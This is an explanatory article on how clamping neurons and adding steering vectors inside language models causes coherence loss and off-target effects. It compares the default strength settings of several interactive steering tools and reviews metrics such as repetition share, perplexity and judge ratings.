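# Coherence loss and off-target effects of clamping neurons in interactive steering tools

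## What clamping a neuron does inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. It computes a very large number of intermediate values for each prediction, and researchers have found that they can change what the model writes by changing some of those values while it runs, which they call steering. An interactive steering tool lets a user pick some of the model's internal units on a web page, set their activity, and read the altered answer. Transluce, a research lab, built its tool Monitor on written descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) produced. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for exploring and steering models, listed 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November 2026.

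Clamping is the simplest operation that interactive steering tools offer. It holds a neuron at a chosen value, regardless of what the model would have computed. Sometimes the output changes as the user hoped. At other times the text becomes incoherent, or it stays readable but the model's behavior changes in some other way. Understanding why requires knowing what a neuron writes and where.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

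The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers depending on the model. This vector starts the token's residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between the streams of different tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, often called a feed-forward layer, which works on one token's stream at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

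*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each block reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier blocks wrote. Each addition stays in the stream unless a later block writes something that cancels it. A vector that a user injects halfway up the stack therefore reaches all later layers through the same channel as the model's own results, and nothing marks it as coming from outside the model.

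Blocks also rescale the stream to a standard size before they read it, so a push of a given length has much less effect when the stream vector is long than when it is short.

### What one neuron writes

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, split the MLP block into its single neurons. If x is the vector the block reads, its output is

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ + b, where aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ).

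The vector kᵢ is the pattern that neuron i detects. The product x · kᵢ measures how well the input matches that pattern, and f is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result aᵢ is the neuron's activation. The neuron adds the vector wᵢ, scaled by aᵢ, to the residual stream, and b is a constant. Training fixes kᵢ, wᵢ and b, so only aᵢ varies from token to token. The neuron can therefore change only how far it pushes the stream along one fixed direction.

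Llama models compute the activation slightly differently, as a product of two terms that both depend on x, and the result can be negative. The writing step, where clamping acts, is the same.

An MLP block typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, each block had 4,096 neurons for a stream of 1,024 dimensions, and a typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a block's neurons.

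### Four interventions

Write a for one neuron's activation, w for its output vector, and h for the residual stream just after the block.

Clamping replaces a with a constant: a ← c. Zeroing is the case c = 0.

Adding a steering vector changes the residual stream h directly, without clamping any neurons: h ← h + s·v, where v is a direction and s is the strength.

Multiplying a neuron's activation by a factor g rescales it: a ← g·a. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to whole activation vectors, using prompts such as "Rome is in", where the model wrongly prefers "France" to "Italy". A multiplier can strengthen, weaken or reverse a neuron's effect, but it can't activate a neuron whose activation is zero.

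Capping changes an activation only when it exceeds a threshold τ. For a neuron with activation a, the rule is a ← min(a, τ). Most published work instead caps the residual stream along a direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) takes a unit vector v, measures the component of the residual stream h along it, p = v · h, and applies h ← h − max(0, p − τ)·v, which leaves tokens with p below τ unchanged. The paper calls the opposite operation, which raises p to τ whenever it is lower, a floor. The terms are not standardized, and *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses "activation capping" for a formula that works as a floor.

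### A clamp is a push of varying size

Suppose a user clamps neuron j to c. Before the clamp the block's output contains the term aⱼwⱼ. Afterwards it contains cwⱼ, and every other term in that block is as it was. Subtract one output from the other and what remains is

(c − aⱼ)wⱼ.

At the block where the clamp acts, clamping a neuron to a value c is exactly equivalent to adding a steering vector along its output weights wⱼ. The vector's strength is c − aⱼ, which changes at every token because aⱼ is the activation the neuron would have had without the clamp. Meek and colleagues write their interventions in the same form, as a multiple of a fixed vector added to the hidden state h. The multiple is constant for addition and depends on h for a cap.

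A three-dimensional example shows the difference. Let w = (0.6, −0.8, 0), which has length 1. On token A the neuron is inactive (a = 0) and the stream after the block is (2, 1, 1). On token B the neuron is active (a = 3) and the stream is (1, 0, 2). Clamping the neuron to 5 adds 5w = (3, −4, 0) to token A's stream, giving (5, −3, 1), but only 2w = (1.2, −1.6, 0) to token B's, giving (2.2, −1.6, 2). The table compares clamping with the other operations.

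| Operation | Rule | Added to the stream | Token A (a = 0) | Token B (a = 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clamp to 5 | a ← 5 | (5 − a)w | 5w | 2w |
| Clamp to 0 (zeroing) | a ← 0 | −aw | nothing | −3w |
| Add a vector, strength 5 | h ← h + 5w | 5w | 5w | 5w |
| Multiply by 2 | a ← 2a | aw | nothing | 3w |
| Cap at 1 | a ← min(a, 1) | −max(0, a − 1)w | nothing | −2w |

A positive clamp changes the activation most on tokens where the neuron would have been off, which in a trained model is most tokens. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reports that in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the median of 400 sampled MLP units was active 7.6 percent of the time, against 48 percent in the same network before training. The natural activation a is usually at or near zero, so the change c − a is usually close to the clamp value c, and a positive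 clamp behaves much like a constant steering vector. Zeroing is far more selective because it changes nothing on tokens where the neuron was already inactive.

The clamp also erases the difference between tokens A and B in this neuron's contribution. That difference was originally 3w, and it carried information to later layers about how well each token matched the neuron's pattern. After the clamp, both contributions are 5w. A steering vector would have shifted both tokens by the same amount and kept the difference.

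Clamping a neuron moves the stream by |c − a| times the length of w, so clamping two neurons to 5 can change the stream by quite different amounts. Zeroing a neuron does not remove the stream's component along w, because other blocks also write along that direction. On token B, that component is 0.6 before any intervention and the neuron's contribution is 3, so zeroing the neuron takes the component to −2.4. A user who wants to hold the component at a chosen level has to intervene on the stream.

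### Clamping a feature instead of a neuron

Some tools offer features where others offer neurons. Features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a finished model's stream vectors out of a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its activation. Training penalizes both reconstruction error and total feature activity, so nearly all the f's are zero for any token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on a token on average, and the active features together accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the stream.

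To clamp a feature, Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream into the autoencoder's reconstruction and an error term, set fᵢ to c in the reconstruction, and add the error term back unchanged. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes the same procedure at layer 19 of Llama-3-8B. The procedure changes the stream by (c − fᵢ)dᵢ, so the algebra for neurons also applies to features.

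A neuron's activation is part of the model's own computation, and clamping it replaces one term in one MLP block's output. A feature, by contrast, exists only in the autoencoder. Its activation is an estimate, based on the whole residual stream, of how strongly a direction is present after all the earlier blocks have added their outputs. A user can also set a feature below zero, which the encoder never does, and this adds a negative multiple of dᵢ to the stream.

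Features also differ from individual neurons. Of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled, 82 percent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any preceding layer.

### Why one neuron stands for several things

Researchers trained autoencoders because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. When Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand, the neurons typically fired in multiple unrelated contexts and were much harder to interpret than the features. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to count these meanings in *NeuronScope*. They collected the texts that most strongly activate a neuron, used language models to break the possible explanations into single conditions, and grouped those conditions into distinct concepts. Neurons averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, depending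 on the layer, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The counts depend on how the method clusters the conditions, so the gap between models deserves less weight than the finding that every average is above two.

The usual explanation is superposition. A space with d dimensions can hold only d directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A model with more concepts to track than neurons can therefore give each concept a direction spread across many neurons, with a little interference between concepts. Any single neuron then takes part in several concepts. This fits what researchers see, but Goodfire called it "still largely an intuition" outside toy models, and Templeton and colleagues describe it as useful but not much tested.

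A clamp always pushes along the whole of w, so if w serves four concepts and the slider's label names only one, moving the slider also affects the other three.

A neuron's label can also differ from the effect of clamping it, because tools usually describe a neuron by the texts that activate it, which depend on kᵢ, while a clamp acts through wᵢ. Geva and colleagues tested how closely the two correspond by checking whether the token that wᵢ most promotes is the one that follows the neuron's top triggering text. In the lower layers this almost never happened. In the upper layers the rate rose to about 3.5 percent, thousands of times better than chance. Requiring an exact match on one token is a strict test, but the result is a reason to treat a neuron's label as a guess about what clamping will do.

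On average, features correspond to single concepts more closely than neurons do, but the match is still imperfect. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of their "Golden Gate Bridge" feature were nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* rejects the feature's name, arguing that the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time the feature is active. The title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) claims a similar level of interpretability for the MLP's own units. The difference between neurons and features seems to be a matter of degree.

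### Two kinds of damage

Coherence loss means that the text stops being fluent, consistent or responsive to the prompt. When Templeton and colleagues clamped features to around 100 times their observed maximum, in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely. The rescaling of the stream helps explain why. Garreau (2026), in *Towards understanding steering strength*, shows that as the strength of an added vector grows without limit, the model's scores for the next token approach values that depend only on the added vector, not on the prompt. If the same vector is added at every position, the same token scores highest every time. A very large clamp has the same effect, because c − a is then almost equal to c whatever the model computed.

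An off-target effect is a change in behavior or ability that the intervention was not meant to cause, and it can occur even when the text stays fluent. Lu and colleagues steered three models away from a direction that tracks their default assistant persona, to test whether the models would take on assigned roles more fully. They did under slight steering, but under stronger steering they tended to speak in a mystical, theatrical way, whatever role the prompt had assigned. Polysemantic neurons are an obvious source of off-target effects, but this one came from adding a vector that Lu and colleagues had built for one purpose from the model's responses in hundreds of roles.

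## The settings that steering tools offer by default

To steer with Transluce's Monitor, a user describes a concept in words and chooses whether to strengthen or deactivate it. They don't have to choose the neurons or the clamp value, because Transluce's defaults set both. Most other tools work on features or steering vectors, and their strength settings use units that can't be converted into one another.

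### Monitor's clamping rule

In its October 2024 write-up of Monitor, Transluce explained how the tool chooses which neurons to steer. Monitor compares the user's words with the neuron descriptions from Choi and colleagues and selects as the steering set the k neurons whose descriptions match best. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or about 459,000 in total, so a set of 500 is about 0.1 percent of them.

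Each selected neuron then gets its own clamp value,

c = λ · q,

where λ is the strength and q is an extreme quantile of that neuron's activations, meaning a value so far out in the tail that the neuron passes it on very few tokens. Neurons differ widely in how strongly they fire, and q puts them on a common scale. At λ = 1 a neuron is about as active as it ever gets in ordinary text, and at λ = 0.5 it is half as active as that. For any λ up to 1, the neuron therefore writes no more to the residual stream than it does on its own strongest inputs.

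The rule also involves a sign, because a Llama neuron's negative activations can carry a meaning of their own. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from layer 28 of the same model. One neuron there promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and it does so only through negative activations, which add −w to the stream. Transluce's descriptions each cover one sign of a neuron's activation, and Monitor clamps the neuron only when the sign matches. (The description that Choi and colleagues generated for this neuron doesn't mention John, so a Monitor user who searched for the name would probably miss it.)

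Transluce's wording doesn't make fully clear how the sign test works. The natural reading is that q comes from the tail with the description's sign, and that Monitor also checks the neuron's activation at each token and doesn't clamp it where the sign is wrong. The wording could also mean that the sign only determines which tail supplies q, and that Monitor clamps the neuron at every chosen token. Transluce (2024) published Monitor's code under an open license, so the exact behavior can be checked there.

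By default, Monitor deactivates a concept by setting 500 neurons to zero (k = 500, λ = 0) and strengthens one by setting 50 neurons to half their extreme activation (k = 50, λ = 0.5). The larger set for deactivation makes sense because zeroing is selective, while strengthening pushes every neuron in the set towards a high value at once. Without steering, the model may rarely or never have all 50 neurons at that level on the same token.

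Monitor clamps neurons only on the tokens of the initial system prompt and user prompt. The clamp affects the reply only indirectly, through attention to the altered prompt. Garreau's result predicts endless repetition when a very large push is applied at every position, including the one where the model is generating text. Clamping only the prompt should make this repetition less likely, but that is an inference from the mechanism, which Transluce did not test.

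### One neuron, worked through

Suppose a neuron's description covers its positive activations and its extreme quantile is q = 4. Strengthening at the default λ = 0.5 sets the target to 2, and deactivating sets it to 0. On the natural reading of the sign test, the effects on three prompt tokens with different activations are as follows.

| Activation before | After strengthening | Added to the stream | After deactivating | Added to the stream |
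| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.7w | 0 | −0.3w |
| 3 | 2 | −1w | 0 | −3w |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | nothing | −0.4 | nothing |

On the second token, the neuron was already above half its extreme value, so "strengthening" it actually lowers its activation. This happens on the tokens that fit the neuron's pattern best. Such tokens are rare, because q lies far out in the tail, but they are most likely to appear in a prompt about the chosen concept.

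If the sign test is read the other way, the third token changes too. Strengthening would move its activation from −0.4 to 2, which adds 2.4w, the largest change of the three. Deactivating would add 0.4w. For a description that covers negative activations, the signs are reversed, so with q = −6 the default strengthening target is −3.

### Neuronpedia: one slider, three meanings

According to *Steering*, the guide to Neuronpedia's current tool, the default method is "Simple Additive", which adds strength × vector to the model's activations. Users find a feature by searching the explanations or entering its source and index, then set its strength with a slider. A separate setting, the strength multiple, multiplies the strengths of all features. In the guide's programming example for Gemma-2-2B, a feature has strength 38.5 and the multiple is 4, so the tool adds 154 times the feature's vector,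 four times what the feature's strength alone would suggest.

Neuronpedia offers two other methods, and the strength means something different in each. "Orthogonal Decomp" multiplies the activations' component along the vector by the strength and leaves the rest unchanged. "Projection Cap" caps that component at the strength. We can see how much this matters with a stream whose component along a unit vector is 0.6, as token B's was in the earlier example.

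| Method | Component at strength 0 | Component at strength 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple Additive | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Orthogonal Decomp | 0 | 3 |
| Projection Cap, as an upper limit | 0 | 0.6 |

A strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged under the default method but removes the direction under Orthogonal Decomp. In Monitor, λ = 0 silences a neuron. Users who assume that 0 means "off" in every tool will therefore sometimes leave the model unchanged and sometimes change it substantially.

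Neuronpedia describes the cap as the method of the Assistant Axis, but the published formula for that method sets a floor. If the tool follows that formula, a strength of 5 would raise a lower component to 5. Neuronpedia's January 2026 demo of the method shows Llama 70B's default replies beside capped ones, which Neuronpedia describes as less harmful and less sycophantic.

Neuronpedia's steering page doesn't steer special tokens unless the user ticks a box. These tokens mark the start of a text or a speaker's turn. Every chat message contains some, so ticking the box applies steering at more positions even if the strength setting is unchanged.

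### Can Neuronpedia's new neurons be steered?

Neuronpedia announced the 8.6 million neurons on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, on November 9, 2026, along with 1.3 million community explanations. The announcement's summary doesn't mention steering. The steering guide allows "any feature on Neuronpedia" in models for which the site runs inference but never lists neurons, so the documentation leaves unclear whether the new neurons work on the steering page. Even if they do, none of the three methods would clamp them, because all three act along a vector.

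A user who can read the model's weights can work around this, because Neuronpedia accepts custom vectors as lists of numbers, each with a layer and a position within that layer. The user can upload a neuron's output vector w, to be added at the input of the next layer, which gives the same kind of push as the neuron itself. The size of this push is constant, whereas a clamp's varies from token to token.

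### miLLM: a wide field with a warning

miLLM, a program that runs a language model with a sparse autoencoder attached, also adds feature directions to the residual stream. As miLLM's *Feature Steering* explains, it multiplies each feature's direction by its strength, sums the results into one vector and adds that vector at every token position. The input field accepts anything from −300 to +300, and the default is 1.0.

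This is the only one of these tools whose developers publish a scale of expected effects. Strengths from 0.1 to 5 count as subtle, 5 to 50 as moderate, 50 to 100 as strong, and 100 to 300 as "very strong / extreme". The developers advise starting at 5 to 20 and warn that values beyond ±100 frequently make the output repetitive or incoherent. The default of 1.0 is below their recommended starting point, and two-thirds of the field's range is in the region they warn about. A new user who keeps the default may well see no change and decide that the feature does nothing.

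The miLLM developers describe its strengths as compatible with Neuronpedia's scale. If so, Neuronpedia's programming example, at a strength of 154, falls in miLLM's extreme band. The example may still be reasonable, because the usable range depends on the autoencoder and the layer, as the miLLM developers also point out. A strength such as 100 is hard to interpret without knowing how long the stream vectors are where the push is applied.

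The strength field applies to each feature separately, and the features' effects are summed, so several modest settings can add up to one large push. If each feature direction has length 1, ten features at strength 20 and at right angles to one another give a combined push of length 20 × √10, or about 63. If all ten point the same way, the length is 200. When a user picks features because they share a theme, the combined push will tend to fall between these two lengths.

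### Goodfire's withdrawn tools

Goodfire's September 2024 preview for Llama-3-8B scaled every intervention to lie between −h_max and h_max, where h_max is the feature's largest activation in the dataset Goodfire used to label its features. Like the limit in Transluce's Monitor, this one adapts to each unit, but Goodfire used a maximum where Transluce uses a quantile. A maximum is less stable because a single unusual text can raise it, and a larger dataset almost always will. Goodfire allowed negative values so that users could block a feature.

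Ember, Goodfire's later programming interface, let users steer without choosing a strength themselves. In Goodfire's *Quickstart*, which uses Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a function called Auto Steer takes a description of the desired behavior, selects features and sets their weights. (Measurements of how well it does this appear later, with the off-target effects.) Users could also search for features by meaning, or find them by comparing two datasets, and set the weights by hand. One example sets two joke features to 0.5 whenever features for pirates are active. Another stops the reply if the pirate features exceed 0.75.

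Neither tool is open to new users. Goodfire announced in February 2026 that it had deprecated both the preview and the interface, so their defaults now matter mainly for interpreting older experiments.

### Presets and fixed strengths

Steer, a public demo from the finance company Ramp, reduces the choice to three buttons. A user names a concept, and the system writes about 70 pairs of sentences that share a structure and differ in topic, such as tracking receipts and tracking workouts. It averages the differences between the model's activations for each pair and gets a steering vector v. During a reply it applies h ← h + c·v at five layers of Gemma 3 27B. According to Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground*, the presets are these:

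| Model | Low | Medium | Strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

The default is apparently medium, as Ramp Labs describes it separately from the lower and stronger settings.

Ramp Labs also reports that Gemma was significantly more sensitive to steering than Qwen, yet Gemma's presets are about twice as high. The number of steered layers probably explains this. Ramp Labs lists 16 steering layers for Qwen and settled on five for Gemma, and additions to the residual stream accumulate. If the vectors are about equally long at each layer, the medium preset adds 16 × 0.39 = 6.2 vector lengths in Qwen and 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 in Gemma. Coefficients are therefore hard to compare without the number of layers.

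Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, lets its customers define steering concepts by example, but whoever runs the server sets one strength in a configuration file. Aleph Alpha's *Enable user-defined steering for a checkpoint* gives 0.062 as a good starting point for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Changing the strength requires restarting the part of the server that runs the model. This prevents users from entering a value that ruins the output, but also from lowering the strength if their concept makes the text incoherent.

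The table puts the settings side by side. "Not stated" means that the maker's documentation of the tool gives no value.

| Tool | Unit of strength | Default | Range | Tokens affected | Warning about damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor | Fraction of each neuron's extreme activation | Strengthen: 50 neurons, 0.5. Deactivate: 500 neurons, 0 | Not stated | Initial system and user prompt | None in the code's introduction |
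| Neuronpedia | Multiple of a vector (additive method) | Not stated; 38.5 × 4 in one example | Not stated | Special tokens optional | None in the steering guide |
| Goodfire preview (withdrawn) | Feature activation | Not stated | Minus to plus the largest observed activation | Not stated | None |
| Goodfire Ember (withdrawn) | Feature weight | Auto Steer chooses; 0.5 in examples | Not stated | Not stated | None; optional stop rule |
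| Ramp's Steer, on Gemma 3 | Multiple of a vector, at five layers | Medium, 0.75 | 0.55, 0.75 or 1 | Not stated | Strong preset trades away quality |
| Aleph Alpha | One value for the whole server | 0.062 for Llama-3.1-8B | Not stated | Not stated | Advice to test for correctness |
| miLLM | Multiple of a feature direction | 1.0 | −300 to +300 | Every position | Beyond ±100, often repetitive or incoherent |

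### What stands behind the numbers

Ramp Labs gives the most evidence for its defaults. It first tested a range of strengths on Qwen for a single concept, its own company, picked three that worked, and reused them for all other concepts. This failed because a strength that gently nudged the model towards expense management could make it incoherent when steered towards "17th-century Dutch painting". For Gemma, it ran a broader sweep over eight sets of layers, five strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, four concepts and eight prompts, and had a language model judge each of the 1,280 replies. With the five layers that Steer now uses, at strength 0.75, none of the replies were degenerate and the average coherence score was 0.858, compared with 0.878 at 0.05.

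The sweep gives decent support for the low and medium presets, but the sample is small. Each combination of layers and strength had 4 × 8 = 32 replies, and zero failures in 32 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9 percent. The sweep provides no support for the strong preset, whose strength of 1 is a third higher than the highest strength tested. Ramp Labs shows Gemma's output degrading into repetition at that strength, but in an illustration that lists many more layers than the five in the tool.

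The presets also don't fix the problem that led to them. Ramp Labs explains that vectors for concrete concepts tend to be longer than those for abstract ones, so at 0.75, the medium preset, "marine biology" is over-steered while "absurdism" barely shows. Three fixed multipliers narrow the range of mistakes a user can make, but the same button will still be too strong for one concept and too weak for another. Rescaling every vector to the same length before applying the strength would deal with the part of the problem that comes from length. Ramp Labs presents the sweep as a way to choose a practical default, not as a general law of steering.

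The other makers give less evidence for their defaults. Transluce tested deactivation on questions that ask which of two numbers is larger. That test covers one kind of error and provides little evidence on whether 50 neurons at λ = 0.5 is a good way to strengthen an arbitrary concept. Goodfire wrote that its preview changed the output meaningfully "while minimizing model performance degradation", but reported no measurement of the degradation. It also observed that some features were easy to steer while very similar-looking ones had little or no effect, so staying within its limits doesn't guarantee a visible result either.

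Aleph Alpha describes a sensible procedure of evaluating a set of completions and balancing the impact of the steering against the correctness of the output, but it doesn't publish the evaluation that led to 0.062. The miLLM developers give no data for their bands, and Neuronpedia doesn't explain its example strengths. In a post on its Jacobian Lens, a separate tool that can swap one concept for another inside a model, Neuronpedia says that smaller models were easy to oversteer. That fits what Ramp Labs saw with Qwen, but it isn't in the steering guide.

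### What the user sees when the text breaks

Neuronpedia and Ramp both show a steered reply next to an unsteered one. This comparison is often enough to detect coherence loss, since anyone can see when a reply has collapsed into a loop. It is much less useful for detecting off-target effects. If steering has made the model worse at arithmetic, the comparison will show it only when the user asks for arithmetic. Random sampling can also cause differences between the replies. A Neuronpedia user can reduce these by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most likely token.

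Neuronpedia also has a presence penalty setting, which can hide damage from steering. The penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, and repetition is one of the most common signs that steering is too strong. With the penalty on, an over-steered model may wander instead of repeating itself, so the user loses an easy cue to turn the strength down.

Goodfire's stop rule is the closest thing these tools have to an automatic safeguard, but it triggers when a chosen concept is too active, not when the text becomes incoherent. If the concept is pirates, for example, a reply can turn to nonsense without triggering the rule as long as the pirate features stay below the threshold of 0.75.

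The *Neuron Persona Library*, a collection of saved replies rather than a live tool, does include a numerical coherence rating. Its makers pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 MLP neurons up and down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?". Claude Haiku 5.5 rated every reply from 0 to 10 for coherence. In 34,220 of the 884,736 final replies, Qwen3-8B said it was someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus.

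The library's strength setting is also better thought out than most. The makers add a multiple of the neuron's output vector,

h ← h + c·w, with c = ±α · r / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w and r is the median length of the stream vectors after that layer. The push therefore always has length α·r, however long w happens to be, and α has the same meaning for every neuron. None of the tools in the table corrects for the size of the stream in this way. The makers start at α = 1.25 and, if the judge finds the reply incoherent, go down to 1, 0.75 and finally 0.5, keeping the strongest push that leaves the reply coherent.

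The makers generated 1,891,603 replies, 1,006,867 more than the number of neurons and directions. They allowed at most three retries for each, so the first setting, 1.25, must have been too strong for at least 38 percent of them. The ratings cover only one prompt, and no human has checked them. The makers also found that under strong pushes about a third of the replies change when the same request runs in a different batch on the hardware, so a setting that gives a coherent reply once may not do so again.

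## How to measure whether a steered model has lost coherence

A coherent reply is fluent, consistent and responsive to the prompt. Each common measure of coherence covers only some of these three qualities, and researchers designed several of them for other purposes, so a broken reply can get a good score.

### What failure looks like as the strength rises

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) show replies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at increasing steering strengths. In one series, they told the model to be funny, asked it how to recycle household items, and added a "humorous" steering vector at every token of the reply. GPT-4.1-mini scored each reply from 0 to 100 for humor and for coherence.

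| Strength | The reply | Humor | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Recycling advice with jokes | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1 | Advice that keeps drifting into film references | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | A list that dissolves into half-sentences | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2 | Fragments joined by the word "like" | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | Little besides "like" | 55.9 | 0.3 |

The steering strength at which text loses coherence depends on the concept. At strength 1.5, a reply steered towards a "passionate" persona still scored about 85 for coherence.

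A steered model can fail while still writing grammatical sentences. In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma-2-9B to explain natural selection while steering it towards "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". Steered with an autoencoder feature, the model described natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic attendees. Another method, at high strength, produced pleasant prose about picnics and friendship that never got to evolution. A third produced gibberish that began "A new and i. there so not of the". With weak steering, the model left out the requested sentiment.

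Strong steering usually ends in repetition. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found that high strengths consistently made summaries repetitive. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, saw repetition at the highest strengths with every method they tried. They also deliberately steered models into answering English prompts in French. For a user who wanted a different effect, that switch would be a failure even if the French were perfect.

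### Counting repeated phrases

The cheapest measure is the share of three-word sequences that have already occurred in the text:

repetition = 1 − (distinct sequences ÷ all sequences).

Repetition can be measured as the share of three-word sequences in a reply that repeat an earlier one. One of Bhalla and colleagues' over-steered replies starts "My favorite fiction author is" and then loops on "the one and only". Cut off after the looped phrase has appeared three times, the reply has 17 words and 15 three-word sequences. Only 9 of those sequences are distinct, so the repetition share is 1 − 9/15 = 0.4. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) uses a stricter measure, which multiplies the distinct shares for sequences of two, three and four words. This reply scores 9/16 × 9/15 × 9/14, or about 0.22, on a scale where 1 means no repetition.

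The repetition share works well when most failures are loops. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, which the next section covers, it correlated at about −0.9 with a judge's fluency ratings.

The repetition share doesn't detect fluent nonsense. When Bhalla and colleagues steered a model towards religion, it wrote that "the piano is actually a Christian Muslim". No phrase repeats, so the repetition share is zero. The gibberish about natural selection would also score well. The measure can miss loops too if it counts whole words. One reply in the same paper ends in "Yoga" followed by "oga" dozens of times without a space, which counts as a single word. Counting tokens instead fixes that.

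### Surprise under the unsteered model

Another approach is to feed the steered text back into the unsteered model and ask how likely it finds each token. The average surprise over N tokens is

S = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N),

and perplexity is e^S. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4) = 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Gibberish scores much higher.

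Repetitive loops have low perplexity because a language model assigns high probability to further repetitions once a phrase has repeated a few times. Suppose a four-token phrase has a perplexity of 4. If it repeats three more times and the model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of all 16 tokens is about 1.5, which is a better score than the phrase had on its own.

*Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) found that steering a Qwen model towards formal language lowered perplexity to 0.72 times the unsteered value at strength 0.4. At strength 0.6, the model wrote "singular and singularly singular" over and over, yet perplexity was only 1.15 times the unsteered value. The paper's rule for discarding destroyed text was a ratio above 10, which would have missed this output. Scoring the same text with an independent Llama model gave a ratio of 1.13, so the low ratio wasn't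 due to using a scorer from the steered model's own family.

*Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) avoids neural scorers for this reason and computes perplexity from counts of short word sequences. A text passes its combined check if a classifier identifies the intended language, the meaning is closer to a correct continuation than to a wrong one, and the log-perplexity is at most two standard deviations above the unsteered average. With an unsteered average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the limit would be 5.8. The check catches an unwanted change of language, which the other measures can easily miss. But it sets no lower limit on perplexity, so a loop of very common phrases might still pass.

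The name of the "coherence" metric in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* can also mislead. The metric is the average log-probability of the text given the prompt, under a separate language model. This is the negative of the surprise defined above, so looping text should also score well on it.

### Ratings from a judge model

A judge model reads the reply and rates it according to written instructions. Wu and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to give three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2:

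- concept: whether the intended concept appears in the reply
- instruction following: whether the reply is related to the user's request
- fluency: whether the text reads naturally

The first attempt used a single overall rating, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the reply followed the instruction. Fluency is also rated because a model can otherwise score well with fragments that mention both the concept and the request.

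The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

and it is 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 1, 1 and 2 give 3/2.5 = 1.2. An ordinary average would be 1.33, exactly what an unsteered reply gets with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. The harmonic mean separates the two, giving the unsteered reply 0.

For a single reply, H, the harmonic mean of the three ratings, can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Steering that has no effect and steering that produces gibberish both score 0, so detecting coherence loss also requires looking at the three ratings separately. Averaging each rating across replies before computing H can hide failures. If one reply is rated 2, 2, 0 and another 0, 2, 2, both have H = 0, but the averaged ratings are 1, 2, 1, so a method could score 1.2 overall without producing a single usable reply.

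Even together, the three ratings don't cover everything in the definition of coherence. The instruction rating measures only whether the reply is on topic, and the judge is told to ignore the reply's coherence. The fluency rating doesn't measure relevance. The reply that treated natural selection as an event with attendees got full marks for fluency (2) and a 1 on each of the other ratings, for a combined score of 1.2, the same as in the example.

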